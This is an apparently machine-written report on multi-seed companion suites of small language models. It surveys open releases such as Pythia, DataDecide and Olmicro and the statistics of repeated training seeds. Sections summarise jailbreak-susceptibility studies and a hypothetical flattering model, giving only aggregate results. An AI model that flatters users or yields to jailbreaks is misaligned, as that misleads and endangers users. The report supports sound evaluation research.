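# Who should fund, run and share multi-seed companion suites for frontier AI models

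## What a companion suite is and which decisions it requires

A companion suite is a set of small language models that share their training data and training method with a much larger one. Frontier models, the largest and most capable systems from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, cost so much to train that doing it twice is rarely practical. A small model is cheap enough to train several times, changing only the random choices made in training. By comparing the copies, researchers can tell which results come from the data and method and which come from chance. Anyone who wants such a suite has to decide how many models it needs, what share of the large model's budget it may take, who trains it, who pays, who may examine which parts, and who builds the next suite when a new frontier model arrives.

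### How training works

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. It takes a sequence of tokens (units of text, usually a word or part of one) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next.

Training starts from random weights. The training program feeds in a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that follow, and computes a score called the loss. The loss is the average of −log q(y | x) over the text, where q(y | x) is the probability the model gave to the token y that followed the context x. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. The optimiser then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the program moves on to the next batch. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf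 and colleagues, 2023) describes runs in which each of these steps covers about 2.1 million tokens and a full run takes some 143,000 steps and 300 billion tokens.

During training, the program can save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Pythia has 154 checkpoints for each model: one from before training began, ten from the first 512 steps, and one for every thousand steps. Each checkpoint is a working model, so a researcher can load it and test what the model could do at that point in training.

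All of this is pretraining. It produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Post-training adds those abilities, for example by training the model to imitate example answers and then on pairs of better and worse ones. Developers divide the two phases further. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a model from the non-profit institute Ai2, lists pretraining on general text, midtraining on specialised material such as mathematics and code, an extension to long documents, and then several stages of post-training, each with its own data and method. The word "recipe" covers the data and its mixture, the architecture, the optimiser settings, the order of the stages and the post-training.

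A random number generator fills in what the recipe leaves open. The seed is the number that starts the generator, and it mainly determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Suites differ in how much they let the seed change. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, varied both, and because their software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, each new seed also produced sequences that no other run had seen. Madaan and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, varied only the initial weights and kept the data loading the same. Whoever plans a suite therefore has to decide what the seed will change, because "ten seeds" can mean different amounts of randomness.

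A seed does not fully determine a training run, because graphics processors do not always carry out the same calculation in exactly the same way, and tiny differences grow over a long run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed and starting weights. By their measure, the new models resembled the original only a little more than a model from a different seed did. A new seed is therefore best treated as a convenient way to get a fresh run.

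### Recipe or chance

Suppose a developer trains a model and finds that it flatters its users. The developer cannot tell from one model whether the flattery comes from the training recipe or from chance in that run. If it comes from the recipe, nearly every model trained the same way would flatter users too, whereas a chance result might not appear in a second run.

Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021), in *The MultiBERTs*, describe this as the difference between an artifact, meaning one trained model, and the procedure that made it. They also give it a formal statement. Let L(s) be the score on some test of the model that grew from seed s. The typical score for the recipe is the average over all possible seeds, θ = E[L(S)], and the natural estimate from n runs is

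θ̂ = (L(s₁) + … + L(sₙ)) / n.

With n = 1 the formula still yields a number, but nobody can tell how far it is from θ, because measuring the spread between runs requires at least two. Adding test questions makes the estimate of L(s) more precise for that one seed, but leaves θ as uncertain as before.

The same gap undermines comparisons. Suppose the rate of flattery is 12 per cent in one model trained with an old data filter and 9 per cent in one trained with a new filter. If retraining with the old filter gives anything from 8 to 14 per cent, the difference means very little, but if it gives 11.5 to 12.5, the new filter probably worked. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which concerns repeated fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) rather than pretraining, compares this to measuring one object twice to learn how precise a ruler is before claiming that two objects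 differ in length.

Chance of this kind matters for safety. Chang and colleagues found that the particular pretraining run matters more than its data in determining which jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) succeed. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) found in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* that disagreement between models trained alike shrinks only slowly as the models grow.

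### From one companion run to a suite

A companion run trains a much smaller model on the data and recipe of a frontier run. A companion suite is a planned set of such runs at several sizes, with several seeds at each size. For example, a suite might include models of 400 million, 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters, with five seeds at each size and twenty checkpoints from every run, for a total of 15 runs and 300 saved models. Differences among the five models of one size show how much chance contributes. Differences between the averages of the three sizes show whether a trait strengthens or fades with scale. The checkpoints show when in training the trait appeared, and whether it appeared at the same point in every run.

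Someone has to decide what "the same recipe" means for a smaller model. Biderman and colleagues kept the data, its order and the batch size constant across Pythia, but set the learning rate (how far the optimiser moves the weights at each step) more than eight times higher for the smallest model than for the largest. The amount of text may also have to change. Delphi, a suite from the open research project Marin, uses a written rule to set the model size, the amount of text and the other settings for a given computing budget, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). According to Marin Community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of one of the models, a run of 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP trained 6.7 billion parameters on 7 billion tokens, and the largest run, at 10²³ FLOP, trained 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. A companion suite also needs such a rule, and the most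 faithful choice would be the one the developer used to scale up to the frontier run.

Even a faithful suite gives direct evidence only about small models. A pattern across three small sizes may not hold for the frontier model, and whether it does may vary by trait.

### Models that resemble companion models

Several kinds of small or public model resemble companion suites but are useful for different questions. The most familiar is the open-weight model, whose developer releases the final weights but withholds most of the data and the training code, and usually releases only one run per size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues faced that limit when they included Alibaba's Qwen models in their study of disagreement, so they paired models of similar size from two generations, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They grouped these pairs separately from their true seed families because the generations may differ in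 data, procedure and architecture as well as by chance. A fully open model, such as Olmo 3, also comes with its data and code, so anyone with enough computing power could train companion runs for it, whereas companion runs for a closed frontier model require the developer's cooperation.

Distillation trains a small model (the student) to imitate the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The student picks up the teacher's traits, including any that arose by chance. Repeating the distillation with new seeds changes only the student's randomness, so it cannot show whether a trait came from the frontier model's training recipe or from chance in that particular run. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a hybrid called an analog model, a small public model trained on the frontier model's data and then distilled from the frontier model.

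Researchers without access to a frontier recipe study an open proxy, a fully open model or suite that stands in for the closed one. It is hard to establish how well a proxy fits, even for people close to the original. Sellam and colleagues at Google retrained BERT, the language model Google released in 2018, with 25 different seeds. The exact original dataset was no longer available, so they used a newer one collected in the same way. On most tests the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 new models, but it beat all of them at recognising duplicate questions and did worse than they did at answering questions about a passage. The team could not fully separate the effects of chance from those of the differences in set-up.

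| Kind of model | Relation to the frontier recipe | Repeated seeds | What researchers can learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion suite | Same recipe at smaller sizes | Yes | What the recipe causes, at small scale |
| Open-weight model | Own recipe, mostly undisclosed | Rarely | How that one model behaves |
| Distilled small model | Imitation of the frontier model's outputs | Rarely | Which habits of one frontier model a small copy reproduces |
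| Analog model | Same data, followed by distillation | Not part of the proposal | A mixture of the data's effects and one model's habits |
| Open proxy | A different, public recipe | In some suites | What that public recipe causes |

Three arXiv searches on 5 December 2026 found no multi-seed suite that a frontier developer had trained on the data of one of its flagship models. The searches did not cover news or developers' websites, and they could not have detected a suite that a company keeps private. Consistent with this result, the most recent study of the subject, by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, took its models differing only in seed from Pythia, DataDecide and Delphi. These families come from EleutherAI, Ai2 and Marin respectively, none of which is a frontier developer.

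Some published work comes close to a companion suite. The company that built BERT also trained the MultiBERTs, which lacked only BERT's exact training data. Madaan and colleagues trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with the architecture of Meta's Llama 2 on their own data mixture. They saved 21 checkpoints from each model, but according to van der Wal and colleagues, those checkpoints were never made public. Marin's Delphi is the closest in form. According to *Meta Models* (2026), it comprises 88 runs on one recipe, with three seeds each at 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP. Marin also publishes intermediate checkpoints, but Delphi's largest model is still far from the frontier.

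### Who would use a suite

A developer's own safety team could use companion models for experiments that it lacks the compute to run on the flagship. Greenblatt, in *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work*, expects the pressure towards small models to grow once AI systems do most of the research and compute becomes the scarce input. In his example, an experiment takes a million forward passes (single runs of a model over some input), while the AI researcher needs only a thousand to set it up. It would then be worth using ten thousand passes of research effort to find an equally valuable experiment on a model that takes a hundredth of the compute to run. Those figures imply that the total compute falls from about 1,001,000 passes to the equivalent of about 20,000. Greenblatt adds that real trade-offs will be less clear-cut, and that extra effort will not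 always recover what a larger experiment would have shown.

Academics outside the companies have more use for the checkpoints and repeated seeds, since many of them study how abilities and biases form during training. Van der Wal and colleagues built PolyPythias for researchers who cannot train even a 410-million-parameter model from scratch. Evaluators, the organisations that test models for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards, normally see one finished model. With a suite, they could run the same test on several models trained with the same recipe and measure how much the scores vary by chance, as Chang and colleagues recommend for jailbreak tests.

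Government institutes have a regulatory reason to distinguish faults caused by the training recipe from faults specific to one run. A recipe fault will probably return in the next model the developer trains the same way. Retraining may remove a run-specific fault, but it may also introduce a new one that nobody has tested for.

### Three jobs inside one question

A companion suite involves three distinct jobs. Someone has to provide the resources, either by giving money or by lending computers and staff. Someone has to train the models, which means working with the recipe, running the machines, and noticing when a run has failed. And someone has to store the weights, checkpoints and records, decide who may see which of them, and answer for that decision.

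The study by Chang and colleagues shows how easily these jobs can be split among organizations. Taiwan's National Center for High-Performance Computing, a public body, supplied computing infrastructure. Researchers at Cerulean Labs and two Taiwanese universities did the training, mostly starting from base models that the DataDecide project had already pretrained and published. Hugging Face, a commercial platform for sharing models, stores the finished weights, but the researchers decided what to release. They published the weights and the label for each response, but withheld the responses, which included answers to harmful requests.

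That team used only public materials and needed nobody's permission. A frontier model's developer owns the training recipe, so only the developer, or people it gives access to, can do the training. Other organizations could still handle the funding and sharing. For example, a government could pay for runs that a developer carries out, and an institute could keep the checkpoints without seeing the training data.

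## What the existing open suites did and who stood behind them

The precedents for a companion suite are open releases with other purposes: to study how training works, to choose between datasets, or to offer a public alternative to closed models. Most come with weights, training data, code and checkpoints. They differ mainly in whether anyone trained the same model more than once. "Runs per size" in the table counts pretraining runs that differ only in their seed.

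| Suite | Who trained it | Sizes (parameters) | Runs per size | Checkpoints | What outsiders get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs (2021) | Google | 110M | 25 | 25 final models, plus 28 checkpoints from each of five runs | Weights and code; BERT's exact data no longer existed |
| Mistral GPT-2 runs (2021) | Stanford University | 124M, 355M | 5 | Intermediate checkpoints | Weights; public dataset |
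| Pythia (2023) | EleutherAI and partners | Eight, 70M to 12B | 1 on each of two datasets | 154 per model | Weights, data, data order, code |
| LLM360: Amber, K2, K2-V2 (2023–25) | LLM360 partners | 7B, 65B, 70B | 1 | 360 for Amber | Weights, data, code |
| OLMo 1 (2024) | Ai2 | 1B, 7B | 1 (the 7B variants differ in design or hardware) | Over 500 per model | Weights, data, code, logs |
| Madaan and colleagues (2024) | Researchers mostly at Meta | 7B | 10 | 21 per run | Published statistics, no weights |
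| OLMo 2 (2024–25) | Ai2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 1 | Thousands in all | Weights, data, code, logs |
| PolyPythias (2025) | EleutherAI and universities | Five, 14M to 410M | 10 | 154 per run | Weights, data order, code |
| DataDecide (2025) | Ai2 and two universities | Fourteen, 4M to 1B | 3 on each of 25 datasets | Over 30,000 in all | Weights, data, code, test results |
| Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid (2025–26) | Ai2 | 7B, 32B; hybrid 7B | 1 | Intermediate, plus each stage | Weights, data, code |
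| Delphi (2026) | Marin | Up to 25B | 3 at two compute budgets | Intermediate | Weights, data, code |
| Instella-MoE (September 2026) | AMD | 16B, of which 2.8B active | 1 | One per training stage | Weights, data mixtures, code |
| Apertus 1.5 (October 2026) | ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS | 8B, 70B | 1 | Major intermediate, plus each stage | Weights behind a gate; data, code |
| Olmicro (November 2026) | Ai2 | Five, 275M to 2.7B | 1 | 1,707 in all | Weights, data, code, logs |

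### From copies of famous models to Pythia

Two groups built the earliest multi-seed suites by replicating well-known models. Google trained 25 copies of BERT for its MultiBERTs. In the same year, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models replicated GPT-2, a text generator OpenAI had released in 2019, in a project called Mistral (unrelated to the French company). *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), which reuses the Stanford models, reports that the team trained five copies of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium, each from its own seed, on about 209 billion tokens. OpenAI had not released GPT-2's training data, so the team used a public imitation called OpenWebText. Google's team also had to use a substitute for its model's original data.

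EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, instead designed Pythia from scratch as a suite for research. Biderman and colleagues surveyed existing model families and found none that met all their conditions, which were public models trained on public data, checkpoints that a researcher could match to the exact text the model had seen so far, and a consistent design across sizes. They also supplied a program that rebuilds every training batch. Stability AI, a company best known for image generators, lent the processors.

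Pythia's data order is fixed, so it cannot explain why a large model behaves differently from a small one trained on the same dataset. But this design also means the suite has no repeat runs with a different data order or different initial weights. Pythia does contain two models of each size, but they were trained on different data: one on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and the other on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicate documents. The shorter copy held 207 billion tokens, so those models went through it about one and a half times.

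A second run would have helped test one of Pythia's own findings. Biderman and colleagues examined whether models did better on tasks whose key terms were common in the training data. In models of 2.8 billion parameters and above, this link appeared after about 65,000 steps, 45 per cent of the way through training. Smaller models mostly lacked it. A second run at 2.8 billion parameters might have shown the change at the same step, much later or not at all. PolyPythias added nine seeds to each of five sizes in 2025, but its largest model has 410 million parameters, so it cannot show whether the change recurs at 2.8 billion.

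Pythia also showed how to repeat only part of a training run. To learn whether the training data caused gender bias, the team repeated the last 7 or 21 per cent of training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The retrained models scored lower on a targeted bias test. Anyone with the checkpoints, code and data order can do this with a fraction of the compute of a full run. But the retrained models all share the same early training, so they can't be used to measure the effect of chance in that part.

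### DataDecide

Ai2 built DataDecide to measure how often experiments on small models lead developers to choose the wrong dataset for a large one. Developers usually compare candidate datasets on small models and train the large model only on the winner, so they never learn whether another dataset would have been better. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, with three seeds for each combination, for a total of 1,050 models. A new seed changed both the initial weights and the order of the data.

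The 25 datasets cover the choices developers face when preparing web text. Some are well-known public collections, such as C4, FineWeb-Edu and Dolma 1.7. Others are the same collections with one change, such as Dolma without its computer code or without its Reddit posts, or a web crawl filtered to keep only the best-rated tenth. Three more mix Dolma and DCLM-Baseline in different proportions. The models range from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and train on about 100 tokens per parameter, five times the standard estimate of the best ratio for a given compute budget. Ai2 sets the batch size and learning rate for each model size using a written rule it calls a model ladder.

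DataDecide has 42 runs for each dataset, covering 14 model sizes with three seeds per size. A companion suite has the same structure, so DataDecide is the fullest precedent that outsiders can use. However, it had a different purpose. Its predictions targeted its own largest models, which have 1 billion parameters, and there was no larger flagship model.

#### How complete the extra seeds are

Some of the 1,050 runs were stopped early. Magnusson and colleagues completed all three seeds at 1 billion parameters, because they used the average of those runs to determine which dataset was actually better. At smaller sizes, they always completed the default seed but stopped the other two if they reached 25 per cent of the target compute budget. That target was the budget of a 1-billion-parameter run, not the small model's own budget, so most of the extra runs finished.

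By a rough calculation, the rule leaves only 50 of the 1,050 runs incomplete, all of them at 750M. Training compute is roughly 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. With the exact parameter counts in the paper, a 1-billion-parameter run takes 7.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which puts the limit at about 1.8 × 10²⁰. The 530M models need 1.7 × 10²⁰ and finish just below it. The 750M models need 3.1 × 10²⁰, so their second and third seeds stop about 58 per cent of the way through, after some 43 billion of 75 billion tokens. Anyone comparing finished models across seeds can leave out that size or compare its three runs at an earlier checkpoint.

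#### What small runs predicted

The study's main measure is decision accuracy. Take every pair of datasets, ask which one the small models favour, and count how often the same one wins at 1 billion parameters:

decision accuracy = pairs where small and large models agree ÷ all pairs.

Ranking the 25 datasets by the scores of 150-million-parameter models ordered about 80 per cent of the pairs correctly, or roughly 240 of 300. Random guessing would get about 150 right. By the 6ND formula, each small run took about 2 per cent of the compute of a large one.

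Magnusson and colleagues expected more from scaling laws, which use several model sizes instead of one. Their standard version first fits a curve that predicts loss from compute C, L(C) = A/C^α + E, and then an S-shaped curve that converts loss into a test score. Extending both curves to the target size gives a predicted score for each dataset. None of the eight versions they tried made better decisions for the same compute than ranking models of one size. The standard version missed the true score by 3.1 percentage points on average, which can easily reverse the ranking of two datasets with similar scores.

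Training several sizes may still be useful, because a ranking at one size can't predict a crossover, where one dataset leads among small models and another leads among larger ones. Magnusson and colleagues often saw such crossovers, though they found it hard to separate real ones from noise. They also tested each scaling law only once, with the default seed, because the method needs finished runs and the other seeds did not always have them, as with the incomplete 750M runs.

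The predictions' accuracy depended heavily on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, models with a hundred-thousandth of the target models' compute ranked the datasets reliably. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, no model smaller than the targets did better than trivial guessing. In the paper's announcement, also called *DataDecide*, Magnusson (2025) named ARC Easy and MMLU, a broad exam of school and professional knowledge, as the tests that took the least compute to predict.

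Small models also became more informative when the team changed how it scored them. Ordinary accuracy counts how often a model gives the right answer the highest probability. A small model may almost never do that on a hard test, but the probability it gives the right answer can still rise as the data improves. When the team used that probability as the score, decision accuracy on two programming tests rose from chance to about 80 per cent. The change did not help with two mathematics tests unless the team scored the large models by probability too. Across five benchmarks, including MMLU and the two programming tests, scoring by probability led to the correct decision more than 80 per cent of the time with 0.01 per cent of the target compute, about as much as one of the 10-million-parameter runs used.

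The repeated seeds explain part of this pattern. For each test, Magnusson and colleagues compared the noise, which is the spread among runs with different seeds on the same data, with the spread between the averages for different datasets. Small models tend to be a reliable guide to choosing datasets when the spread between datasets is large relative to the noise. MMLU had little noise, and ARC Easy had a wide spread between datasets. On most tests, the standard deviation between seeds at 1 billion parameters reached 2 percentage points for some datasets.

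The result is encouraging for companion suites, but only within narrow limits. Going from 150 million to 1 billion parameters takes about fifty times the compute, a far smaller jump than the one to a frontier model. The tests were multiple-choice exams and a few programming and mathematics problems, and the models had no post-training, so the study did not test whether flattery, deception or refusals carry over from one size to another. It also kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed.

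#### What Ai2 released

The team released the weights, the datasets and the test results. The model card for *DataDecide c4 4M*, one of the smallest models, lists 350 downloads, one for each combination of dataset and model size. Each download contains the models from all three seeds. Ai2 licensed the models and code under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence, and the training data under ODC-BY, an open licence for databases. Ai2 was still uploading the intermediate checkpoints when it launched the suite in April 2025.

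Magnusson and colleagues reported using roughly 820,000 hours on H100s, the Nvidia processors common in data centres at the time, and gave this as a reason for publishing everything, so that nobody would have to repeat the work. *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* describes a related set of reference models from LAION, a German non-profit, which trained standard designs on several public datasets so that others could check their own results against them.

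The team behind the release got its compute over a long period, and had to fix its configurations early and keep them unchanged so that the last models would be comparable with the first. A developer that trains a companion suite in the gaps between larger jobs would need to do the same.

### Ten larger models that outsiders cannot use

A year before DataDecide, Madaan and colleagues did ten training runs of a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters. Each run covered 210 billion tokens and took about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP by the 6ND formula, some twelve times as much as DataDecide's largest run. They published how much the scores varied between runs on a range of benchmarks, so anyone can judge whether a small gain on one of them could be due to chance.

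The ten models stayed private, so other researchers cannot run new tests on them, look inside them, or give them safety training to see whether they respond alike. Chang and colleagues could begin their jailbreak study by downloading DataDecide's models, whereas a similar study at 7 billion parameters would have required Madaan and colleagues' permission or ten new training runs.

Marin's Delphi has since made runs of that scale public. It includes three seeds trained with 10²² FLOP each, slightly more compute than one of the private 7-billion-parameter runs used. Three runs give a much rougher estimate of the spread than ten. Marin depends on Google for its hardware, since it trains on TPU chips that Google lends to researchers.

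### Large open models, one run at a time

Most groups that release everything have used their compute for larger models, more text or newer designs. LLM360 is an early example. The companies Petuum and Cerebras started it in 2023 with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi to make the whole course of training public. They published 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model, along with its training data in the order it was used. The project later produced K2, with 65 billion parameters, and K2-V2, with 70 billion. Researchers can follow each of these runs closely but have no second run of the same recipe for comparison.

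Ai2's main series developed in much the same way. When Ai2 launched OLMo in early 2024, one of its researchers introduced it in the AI newsletter Interconnects as a set of 7-billion-parameter models and one 1-billion-parameter model. Weights & Biases' *Allen Institute for AI Releases OLMo* lists four variants at the larger size, with different architectures, optimisers and hardware, and over 500 checkpoints for each model. The variants differ by design, so they cannot serve as seeds, although a pair that differed almost only in hardware would come close.

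The next generation, OLMo 2, had four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. The largest model extended the recipe of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter ones and trained on up to 6 trillion tokens, against 5 trillion for those two (Ai2's *OLMo 2*). Ai2 also released a separate collection of frequent checkpoints from the first part of training at the smallest size, when the model changes fastest (Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*). After Olmo 3, Ai2 released a 7-billion-parameter hybrid model, which replaces part of the usual attention mechanism with layers that carry a running summary of the text. Ai2 (2026) released versions from before post-training and after each of its two rounds, along with the intermediate checkpoints and the training code. Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B* gives the model's licence as Apache 2.0.

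#### Apertus and Instella-MoE

Three Swiss public institutions produced Apertus. They are the universities ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. They trained two models, of 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens using CSCS's Alps machine, and released version 1.0 in September 2025. In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe extending both models to images and audio. They released the intermediate checkpoints, separate weights for each stage of post-training, the code and a full list of downloadable datasets, though users must accept terms before downloading the models.

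Two features of version 1.5 limit what researchers can learn from it about its recipe. First, it continues from the weights of version 1.0, so chance effects of the original run may have carried over, and repeating only the new training would not expose them. Second, the two sizes no longer share the same recipe. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 4 trillion further tokens and the larger one on about 2 trillion, and only the smaller one went through a final stage that aligned it with the project's published charter. Size is therefore only one possible cause of any difference in their behavior. These choices were reasonable for making two good models, but a companion suite would have to avoid them.

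AMD, a chip maker that competes with Nvidia, released Instella-MoE in September 2026. The team trained it from scratch on AMD's own processors with 7.1 trillion tokens (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026, *Instella-MoE Technical Report*). It is a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, of which it uses only 2.8 billion for any one token. Many leading models now use this kind of design, but nearly all the multi-seed suites consist of models that use every parameter for every token. The team published the settings, data mixtures and code, along with six checkpoints, one from the end of each main training stage. Researchers can use the checkpoints to compare stages, but can learn little from them about what happened within a stage.

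Repeated seeds would also have strengthened a comparison in the Instella-MoE work. Before the main run, Liu and colleagues trained trial versions on 200 billion tokens each and found that a change to the attention mechanism raised the average score from 49.86 to 50.33. That gain of half a point is hard to interpret without knowing how much the average varies when only the seed changes. The 2-point spread that DataDecide found on individual tests is not directly comparable, because an average over many tests is less noisy. The middle stage adds another complication because the team averaged the weights of several models trained on different data mixtures, so the checkpoint from that stage combines several runs.

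#### Olmicro

Ai2's newest release, Olmicro, came out on 30 November 2026 and is the closest in spirit to Pythia. *Introducing Olmicro* explains that researchers had asked for small open models they could study on modest hardware, and that Pythia had become dated, with its largest model scoring about as well as random guessing on MMLU.

Olmicro has five models, each a different size, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 trained all five in the same three stages. The first used between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens, depending on the model's size, and the other two used 100 billion each. That is well over a thousand tokens per parameter, far more than DataDecide used and closer to how companies train small models for everyday use. Ai2 saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for most of training, 1,707 in all, and also included the logs and some shorter experiments with other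 architectures.

Ai2 fitted a trend line to the four smaller models and predicted the largest model's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points. This is encouraging for using small models to learn about large ones, but it is a single prediction based on one run at each size. Other seeds would have changed both the trend line and the largest model's score, and nobody yet knows by how much.

Pretraining the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 processors, while the largest takes about a week on sixteen such machines. Because the data and code are public, a university group with one such machine could add several seeds at 275 million parameters in a week or two. That would turn part of Olmicro into a multi-seed suite, much as van der Wal and colleagues did with Pythia.

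### Size or repetition

Three of these projects used almost the same amount of compute. By the 6ND formula, DataDecide's 1,050 models of up to 1 billion parameters took about 9 × 10²² FLOP in total. The ten 7-billion-parameter models of Madaan and colleagues together took about the same, as did the largest Olmicro model alone, which has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on a great deal of text. The formula is only approximate, especially for a hybrid design like Olmicro's, but the figures are close enough to show that money alone does not explain the shortage of repeated runs.

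The projects' aims probably explain more. Xu et al. and Liu et al. compare their models with others of similar size, and a second run of the same recipe would double the cost without raising the score. PolyPythias and DataDecide aimed to study training itself, so they didn't need to outperform other models. The largest repeated runs in Stanford's Mistral project, PolyPythias and DataDecide each took only 4 to 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Delphi raised the public maximum for repeated runs to 10²² FLOP. The first version of the larger Apertus model took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a single run, about 600 times as much.

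No suite in the table is known to use a closed flagship model's training data. Most use text that anyone can obtain, which lets others rebuild a training batch or add a seed years later. Companies do not publish the data behind their flagships, so a companion suite for one of those models could not be as open as Pythia or DataDecide unless the developer released that data.

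## How many sizes, seeds and checkpoints a suite needs

The open suites have between one and 25 runs per model size, and between six and several hundred checkpoints per run. The right numbers for a companion suite depend on how much the trait being studied varies by chance. Answers to individual questions and failures under particular jailbreaks change a great deal from run to run, while average test scores hardly change.

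### Ten runs of the same model

PolyPythias, by van der Wal and colleagues, has ten runs at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Within each size, nearly every seed reached about the same average accuracy on multiple-choice tests. But models with similar scores often gave different answers. The team measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects the rate of agreement for luck:

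κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5 around step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. On a test with four equally common answers, chance agreement is 25 per cent, so a kappa of 0.5 means two models agree on about five questions in eight.

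Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters had a sudden jump in loss during training (a "loss spike"), and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations below the average for their size. None of the other 48 runs did this. To find out when the trouble began, the team sorted the checkpoints into five states using statistics of the weights, and traced each run's path through the states. The two bad runs left the usual path long before their scores dropped. But the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final score reliably, so using it to stop bad runs early would save little compute.

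Two bad runs in ten give a very rough estimate of the true rate of bad runs, with a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 56 per cent.

### Which jailbreaks succeed, and how often

PolyPythias contains only base models. To study jailbreaks, Chang and colleagues took DataDecide's 75 base models of 1 billion parameters, three for each of 25 data recipes. They gave each one the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples, producing 150 models. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and an automatic judge classified which responses were refusals.

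This produced a non-refusal rate for each prompt and model. The team correlated these rates between pairs of models, correcting for the noise from having only 20 responses per prompt. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two models had the same pattern of strong and weak points. The average correlation was 0.984 for models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 for models from different pretraining seeds of one recipe, and 0.779 for models from different recipes. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. For one recipe, the team also tested models with 150 and 300 million parameters, and a new pretraining seed again lowered the correlation substantially.

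How often a model failed to refuse depended more on its recipe, which accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in overall failure rates. The pretraining run accounted for 32 per cent and the post-training seed for 19 per cent. These estimates are imprecise, and the interval for the recipe's share runs from 12 to 70 per cent. Still, they suggest that a developer could use companion models to learn something about how often models from its recipe fail, but much less about which prompts the frontier model will fail to refuse.

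Estimating even the overall failure rate requires several runs. Chang and colleagues found that comparing two recipes using one model from each reversed the order given by the six-model averages in 23.4 per cent of cases. A single model's failure rate had a standard error of 3.44 percentage points as an estimate of its recipe's average, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. Using three pretraining runs reduced the error to 1.99 points.

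The automatic judge missed many refusals, which raised its estimate of the average failure rate to 53 per cent. After correcting for these errors, the team estimated a rate of about 28 per cent. However, human labels for four of the models also showed closer agreement within a pretraining run than between runs.

#### Running the same seed again

By the same correlations, Chang and colleagues' two same-seed reruns were only slightly more similar to the original than runs with different seeds were to each other. After safety training, models from the three runs correlated with each other at 0.844. For the same recipe, the correlation was 0.814 between different seeds and 0.985 within one run.

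Other measures can hide this divergence. *Variance-Adaptive Muon* (2026), which compares optimisers, repeated runs of several small models with the same seeds, and the results stayed within 0.0029 of the originals. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) reports that even an extremely small disturbance early in training reliably sends a run towards a different final network, but that the effect weakens quickly as training goes on. Starting several runs from one late checkpoint would therefore save compute but be a poor substitute for new seeds, since the runs would share most of the randomness that the suite is meant to measure.

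### The arithmetic of seeds

With n runs, the 95 per cent interval for a recipe's average score is

mean ± t × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation between runs and t is a multiplier that allows for having estimated s from the same few runs. The multiplier is 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten, so the interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side with three runs and 0.7 with ten. If a share p of runs are outliers, the chance that a suite contains at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies these and related standard formulas, assuming that scores follow a bell curve and that one run in five is an outlier, as at 410 million parameters in PolyPythias.

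| Seeds | Interval for the average (standard deviations either side) | Range for the true standard deviation (multiples of the estimate) | Chance of at least one outlier | Difference between two recipes that a test would detect 80% of the time (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 49% | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 67% | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 89% | 1.3 |
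| 20 | 0.5 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 99% | 0.9 |

Three seeds give an especially poor estimate of how much scores vary by chance, because the true spread could be six times the estimate. They also make outliers hard to recognise. In a group of n runs, no score can be more than (n − 1)/√n standard deviations from the group's average. This limit is 1.2 for three runs and 1.8 for five, so the two-standard-deviation rule that van der Wal and colleagues used cannot flag any outliers in a group of fewer than six runs.

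*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) compares two reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a program by trial and reward. Their performance differed by about 1.3 standard deviations. The comparison did not detect this difference with five seeds per algorithm, but did with ten.

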